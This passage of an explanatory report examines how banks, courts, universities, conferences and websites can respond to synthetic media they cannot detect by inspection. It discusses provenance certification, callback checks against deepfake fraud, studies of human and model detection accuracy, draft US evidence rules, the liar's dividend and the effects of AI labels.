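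The drawback is that certification helps little until many people use it. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 clips, of which 900 are camera recordings and 100 are synthetic:

| What carries a readable mark or signature | Clips identified | Clips still in doubt | Synthetic share of those in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the synthetic clips | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| 10% of the camera recordings | 90 | 910 | 11% |
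| 90% of the camera recordings | 810 | 190 | 53% |

At 10% adoption, the newsroom can confirm that 90 clips came from a camera but learns almost nothing about the rest. At 90%, it can confirm most of the real clips, and a clip without a signature becomes suspicious. Some unsigned clips will still be real, possibly including the most important ones, such as footage from a witness with an old phone or from someone who removed the record to avoid being identified.

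For pictures and recordings of events, certification is the better long-term approach, because it can still work when nobody can see the difference between real and synthetic content and forgers refuse to cooperate. Watermarks are quicker to introduce and already cover far more content, so there is little reason to delay using them until cameras can certify what they record.

Text is different because writing has no equivalent of a camera. A signature can prove that a newspaper published an article or that a student submitted an essay, but not that a person thought of the words. Even if a program recorded every keystroke, the writer could be copying a model's output from another screen. Certification can therefore establish who takes responsibility for a text, but evidence of who wrote it has to come from watermarks, detectors or watching the person write.

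## What institutions can do when content cannot be judged by inspection

When a file has no watermark or signed record, and nobody can tell from the content whether it is real, an institution has to look for evidence elsewhere. A bank can call the customer, a court can question the person who took a photograph, and a university can watch students write.

These checks take time and money, so institutions have to plan them separately for each use. They should ask what harm an error would do, who would suffer it and whether another source of evidence exists.

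For payments, the cost of an error often settles the matter. Suppose a check costs k and stops a share r of frauds, each of which would lose L. The check is worth making if the probability of fraud, p, is high enough that:

p × r × L > k

If calling back to confirm a $100,000 transfer costs $20 in staff time and stops 90% of frauds, it saves money on average when more than one request in 4,500 is fraudulent. Staff can call back for every large transfer without judging whether a voice sounds right.

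Accusing someone is different, because a wrong accusation does harm of its own. It is justified only if:

probability of guilt > cost of a wrongful accusation / (cost of a wrongful accusation + cost of a missed case)

If a university considers a wrongful accusation 20 times as bad as a missed case, it needs to be at least 95% sure before accusing a student. A detector that misjudges 1% of human essays and 1% of synthetic ones falls short when 10% of essays are synthetic, because only 92% of its flags are right. The university can easily set the threshold too low, because false flags mainly harm the student.

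### Payments and family emergencies

Early in 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with deepfakes that looked and sounded like the officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers worth about US$25 million and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Checking before making the transfers would have prevented the loss.

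Impersonating a manager or supplier to redirect a payment is an old fraud that doesn't need AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $2.77 billion in losses from the email version of this fraud in 2024. That figure doesn't separate out cases with cloned voices or faces, so it doesn't show how much AI has added to the losses.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes why the usual precautions work less well than they did. Companies taught employees to look for spelling mistakes and awkward phrasing, which language models don't produce. A fraudster who has broken into a real email account can pass technical checks on the sender and imitate the owner's style. Some systems can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Voice verification systems, which many organisations use as a second proof of identity, have error rates of up to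 23% on high-quality synthetic speech.

An email, a phone call and a video meeting can all come from the same fraudster, so their agreement is not independent evidence that a request is real. Calling back is a stronger check because the employee chooses the channel. To answer that call, the fraudster would need control of the real person's phone as well as a copy of their voice. The employee has to use a number that was on file before the request arrived, since a fraudster can put a false number in the message or fake the caller ID.

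The same method works for a parent who gets a call from a crying child asking for money. The parent can hang up and call the child's number, then try someone likely to be with the child. Fraudsters often explain in advance why the child won't answer the phone, for example by saying it is broken. A family code word agreed in person covers that case, because no model can learn it from recordings. But a frightened relative may forget the word, and a family that shares it by text message may give it away.

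Banks can also delay large transfers to new recipients, which gives customers time to make these checks after the pressure of the call has passed. If one such transfer in 2,000 is fraudulent, the bank delays 1,999 honest payments for each fraudulent one. Those delays are justified when someone's savings are at risk but not when only $50 is, so the length of the delay should depend on the amount.

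### Photographs as evidence

Small disputes often depend on a photograph of a cracked screen or a dented car. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested how well people and AI models judge such pictures. They collected 200 real photographs, had GPT-4o describe each one, and gave the descriptions to six image generators. They used one image per description from each generator, without selecting the most convincing ones.

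The 136 participants had no forensic training and were right 64.8% of the time. They recognised 93% of the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus as synthetic, but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They also wrongly flagged 35.8% of real photographs, so they flagged Gemini's images noticeably more often than real ones. Tan and colleagues call the Gemini result indistinguishable from chance, but it should be compared with this false-positive rate. Participants' balanced accuracy on Gemini's images was 56%, with a d′ of about 0.3, which is above chance but far too low to decide a claim.

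Participants also rejected 51.3% of the real receipts. They often pointed to creases, warped edges or uneven text, all of which are normal on thermal paper. Thinking for longer didn't help. The slowest fifth of answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 72% for the fastest fifth. A company that told its staff to be more suspicious would probably refuse honest claims more often.

The four AI models in the test made the opposite mistake. None flagged a real photograph, but on average they caught only 44% of the synthetic images and 5.9% of those made by Gemini-3-Pro-Image. A flag from one of these models would be strong evidence of a fake, but a pass would mean very little. If 10% of the pictures in a set of claims came from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, a picture that an average model passed would still have a 9.5% chance of being one of them. Newer models have done better on portraits and might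 do better here too.

Asking several models whether an image is synthetic helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. All four models tested missed the same 38.8% of synthetic images, compared with about 10% if their mistakes had been independent. Adding people helps more, because they notice different things. One participant rejected a picture of burnt toast beside freshly diced tomatoes because nobody would serve them together, while all four models judged it real with high confidence. But most people and most models were both wrong on 15.2% of images.

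The participants were online volunteers who couldn't zoom in, and nearly all of those who explained their answers wrote in Chinese. They also lacked the case file and witnesses that a court has, so a low score on pictures alone doesn't mean that courts can't reach the truth.

An online shop has less evidence to work with. Tan and colleagues cite reports that customers allegedly sent AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods to get refunds, and that platforms couldn't tell whether the pictures were real. The shop can ask for the item back, but for a $10 product the postage may cost more than the refund. It could instead inspect a random sample of items and limit how many refunds a customer can get without returning anything, since a better image generator can't change an item's condition or a customer's refund history.

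### Court rules

In US federal courts, a party that offers a recording needs only enough evidence that a jury could find it genuine. A witness who knows the speaker's voice can provide that evidence. Such testimony is weak protection against voice cloning, since listeners judged a real voice and its clone to be the same person in about 80% of cases.

The federal judiciary has drafted a rule for deepfakes, 901(c), but has not adopted it. Under the draft, a party that calls an item a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is one, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not genuine, as UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* explains. The committee kept the draft in reserve so that it could act quickly if a problem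 appeared.

A separate proposal, Rule 707, covers evidence that a party openly presents as machine-generated, such as the output of an analysis program. It would apply the reliability test courts already use for expert witnesses. After six months of public comment, the judiciary's senior rules committee sent the proposal back for further study in June 2026, along with the deepfake question (Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). The advisory committee scheduled an October symposium on whether either rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

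The main argument for waiting is that few judges have seen the problem. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a claim that evidence was a deepfake. A November 2025 search, cited in testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), found no reported case about a deepfake offered as evidence. But the survey can't count fakes that nobody challenged, and the search may have missed rulings by trial courts. Tan and colleagues mention one such ruling, in which a California court rejected an AI-generated video of a supposed witness and penalised the party that submitted it.

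The two-step draft prevents a party from forcing its opponent into expensive authentication just by saying "deepfake". But the first step could be hard for someone who really is the victim of a good fake. If no expert can find a flaw in the recording, the victim needs other evidence, such as proof of having been elsewhere or access to the device that supposedly made the recording. Courts could reduce this problem by ordering the other side to hand over the original file and device early in the case.

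Canada has made more progress with guidance. The Canadian Judicial Council published guidelines on digital evidence in October 2026 (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). They don't change the law. They warn judges about both fake evidence and false claims that real evidence is fake, and tell them to decide such claims from the rest of the evidence (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*). In one Ontario case that the guidelines cite, the court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving, but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. Ontario is also drafting rules for civil cases (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

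### Exams and peer review

When researchers secretly submitted 63 AI-written answers to take-home psychology exams, markers flagged only four. The AI answers also got better marks on average than the students' own, according to Indicator. If a course ranks its students, each undetected AI answer can lower the rank of students who did their own work.

A detector would have caught more of the answers, but a university would then have to prove its accusations. Supervised exams avoid the problem, because the person watching knows who wrote the answer. But they favour people who write quickly, and they can't test whether a student can research a subject for a month.

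For longer work, a teacher can have a short conversation with each student about what they submitted. At fifteen minutes each, talking to 200 students takes 50 hours, or ten hours if the teacher talks to a random fifth of them. A conversation tests whether students understand their essays, not whether they wrote them, so someone who had carefully studied a model's essay could pass. That may be acceptable in a history course, which is mostly meant to teach understanding, but not in a writing course, where students need to do some of their writing under supervision.

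Academic conferences can't supervise their authors, and some have started to act on detector results alone. In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran the detector Pangram on every submission to its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Nakajima and Mizuno report that it rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, without review.

That percentage implies about 970 submissions. In Nakajima and Mizuno's own test, Pangram's false positive rate was very unlikely to be above 0.11%. At that rate, Pangram would have wrongly flagged about one paper if people had written all 970. False flags are therefore probably a small share of the 178, although the test used edited abstracts, not full papers.

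Missed papers are a bigger problem for fairness. In the same test, Pangram missed few of GPT-5's abstracts but most of Muse-Glimmer's. Two authors who relied on AI equally could therefore get opposite results because they chose different models.

A flag also doesn't show that a paper is bad. Nakajima and Mizuno cite estimates that language models had modified up to 22% of computer science papers by September 2024, and they point out that models help authors who struggle with English. The same tools make polished prose a poorer sign of careful work. Reviewers can still check data, code and proofs, whoever wrote the text. An opinion piece gives them less to check, which may be why a conference would start with position papers. If the problem is too many submissions, a limit per author would address it without anyone judging the writing. When a paper is flagged, a conference could ask for drafts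 or notes before deciding.

### Proving that a person is behind an account

A website that can't recognise bots by what they write can ask for proof that each account belongs to a different person. In the most careful designs, a government office or other issuer checks someone's identity once and puts a digital credential on their phone. When they join a website, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It also produces a code that is always the same for that person on that website but different on every other website. The website can therefore refuse a second account, but two websites can't compare codes to learn that they share a user.

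The main objection is privacy. The issuer still knows who has a credential, and a careless design or changes demanded by a government could link people's accounts to their names. Dissidents and victims of abuse would have the most to lose. People without identity documents might also be shut out entirely. Some systems scan bodies instead of checking documents, but people can't change their irises if the scans leak. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority temporarily stopped Worldcoin, which scans irises to prove personhood, from collecting data in the country.

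A credential also doesn't prove that its owner wrote the posts, since the owner can let a model write them all or rent the account to someone else. If people rent out their credentials for $5, a thousand accounts cost $5,000, which is expensive for a spammer but cheap for a government that wants to influence an election.

Credentials are useful where the number of accounts matters, as in online polls, product reviews and free trials. They don't show whether a post is true or who wrote it. For most discussion, they seem to add too little to justify the loss of privacy, so a website could require a credential to vote but not to join the discussion.

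### The liar's dividend

When people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a real recording can claim it is fake. Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of such a lie the "liar's dividend".

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation, in five experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive. Some then read a statement in which the politician called the story misinformation. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents.

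When participants had only read about the scandal, the two versions of the lie raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with saying nothing. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* reports that opposition to the politician fell by 10 to 12 percentage points, to around a third of participants. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile. The lie also worked better than an apology, though a fact-check could eliminate the gain.

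Video was much harder to deny. Only one of four comparisons found that denial helped, when it blamed opponents, in an experiment just after the 2022 elections. Most people had not yet seen what current video generators can do, but awareness of deepfakes was already growing. The share of participants who had never heard of them fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in the one after the elections.

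A later experiment found that politicians can benefit from falsely calling real video fake, too. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, real footage of one of two American politicians slurring their words. Participants then read either an apology from the politician or the politician's false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, they rated the politicians at about 4.2 after the false claim and about 3.0 after the apology.

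This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier results for video, which compared the lie with silence. An apology admits the offence, so much of the gap may come from the damage done by apologising. The lie did make participants more likely to think the video was fake, but that belief accounted for only about a sixth of the lie's advantage in the ratings. The participants also didn't know the politicians and couldn't vote for them.

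Neither team found that a single false claim lowered trust in the media. Repeated claims over several years might lower it, but these experiments couldn't test that.

Institutions can prepare so that people gain less by falsely calling a real recording fake. A newsroom that keeps the original file and the name of the person who filmed it can answer the claim the same day. Judges and editors can also ask the person making the claim for reasons, because "it could be AI" is true of almost any recording and isn't evidence that a particular one is fake.

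### What labels and suspicion do to real content

"AI-generated" labels are meant to show how something was made, but people also treat them as a sign of whether it is true. In a 2024 experiment by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, summarised by Indicator, such a label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines by 2.66 percentage points. It did so whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or a model had written it. A "false" label lowered perceived accuracy by 9.33 points. The researchers attribute the distrust of headlines labelled "AI-generated" to readers assuming that AI had done all the work.

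A 2025 study of over 1,300 people in Europe and the United States found the same pattern for images. More than 75% wanted AI labels in their feeds, but the labels barely helped them judge what was accurate. The labels made people slightly more likely to disbelieve true posts and to believe posts with pictures labelled as human-made.

These effects are small, and the law now requires many of the labels anyway. Platforms can still choose better wording. For example, "AI translated this article" is more informative than "AI-generated". A misleading post also needs a correction identifying what is misleading, whether or not its author used AI.

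Suspicion can also spread without labels. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compared how people in Sudan reacted to a real deepfake and to a recording that the man in it said was a deepfake. They generally distrusted both, but trusted the alleged deepfake less and were more uncertain about it. Many of their reasons had nothing to do with how the recording sounded. One person told the man who alleged the deepfake that he wasn't important enough for anyone to fake his voice. The study compared only two cases, so the difference could easily come from the people or politics involved.

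Groups have formed online to judge whether pictures and videos are AI-generated. Jaron Mink and other researchers analysed more than 13,000 posts and 222,000 comments from two such communities on Reddit, according to De Vos (2026), in *The rise of AI suspicion*. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) offers a cautiously hopeful view of one of these communities. Its researchers recorded whether commenters relied on visible details or on other evidence, such as a picture's source or their own knowledge of the subject. A discussion can succeed where a vote fails because one member who finds the original photograph can correct everyone else.

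This evidence shows who is harmed by misplaced suspicion, such as customers with creased receipts and writers whose style reminds someone of a chatbot. It doesn't measure how much suspicion has grown in the general population.

### Does a fake have to be believed to do harm?

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt the most dramatic warnings about synthetic content. People faked photographs and put false captions on real ones long before generative AI, and they still do. Indicator summarises a study of about 90,000 misleading posts on X, in which only 5% contained AI-generated content, though those posts were more likely to go viral. People also judge a claim by who makes it and whether it fits what they already know, so a perfect picture from an unknown account may persuade few.

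Past elections support the sceptics. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) describes a gap between repeated warnings and what happened, and calls the public cases from the two years before the vote isolated or even anecdotal. In one of the most serious, soldiers in Gabon attempted a coup in January 2019 after President Ali Bongo appeared in a real video that they believed was fake. Generators have improved a lot since then, so 2020 is weak evidence about the next election. But better fakes don't remove the other reasons political persuasion is difficult.

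The argument is much weaker for fraud. A political fake has to sway many voters to change a result, while a fraudster needs to fool only one person with access to money. The Arup employee relied on the apparent source, as sceptics say people do, but the fraudsters had faked that source.

Fake sexual images may do nearly as much harm when viewers know they are fake. The person whose face appears in them can still suffer humiliation and harassment, which even a perfectly accurate detector wouldn't prevent. In 2019, the security firm Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as non-consensual pornography.

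An experiment with political deepfakes suggests why corrections aren't enough. Fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe the videos but didn't repair the politicians' reputations, according to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*. The negative feelings had largely faded within a week. They may not fade as quickly when the target is a private person whose classmates or colleagues keep sharing a sexual image.

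The right response to an intimate image published without consent is to remove it quickly, which doesn't require establishing how it was made. The US Take It Down Act follows this approach by covering both real and AI-generated images, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

### When to change practice

An institution can only use detectors that exist, so it doesn't have to wait for the best possible detector to fail before acting. For many uses, existing detectors have already failed. The thresholds below are suggestions that each institution should adjust to its own costs.

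| Use | Failure that matters | Observation that should trigger a change | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large payments and urgent calls from relatives | Unaided people | Listeners miss more than 10% of cloned voices (already about 39%) | Call back on a stored number |
| Voice as proof of identity at a bank | Maintained detector | It misses more than 1% of clones from generators its developers haven't seen | Confirm on the customer's own device |
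| Refunds for damaged goods | Unaided people and general-purpose models | Inspections of a random sample find undamaged items | Require returns for more claims |
| Court exhibits | Maintained detector | Detectors disagree on test recordings whose origin is known | Rely on the original device, its history and witnesses |
| Coursework that counts towards a degree | Unaided markers | Markers miss most AI-written answers in a blind test (already happened) | Supervise the writing or discuss it with the student |
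| Screening of papers | Static detector, between updates | It catches less than 90% of a new model's text | Stop automatic rejections until an update passes the same test |
| Online polls and reviews | Unaided people | Moderators can't pick out test bots planted among real users | Allow one vote or review per verified person |
| News footage | Maintained detector | It misses more than 10% of fakes that have circulated online (already happened) | Find a witness or second recording before publishing |
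| Sexual images | None, because the harm doesn't depend on detection | The person shown reports the image | Remove it without first deciding whether it is real |
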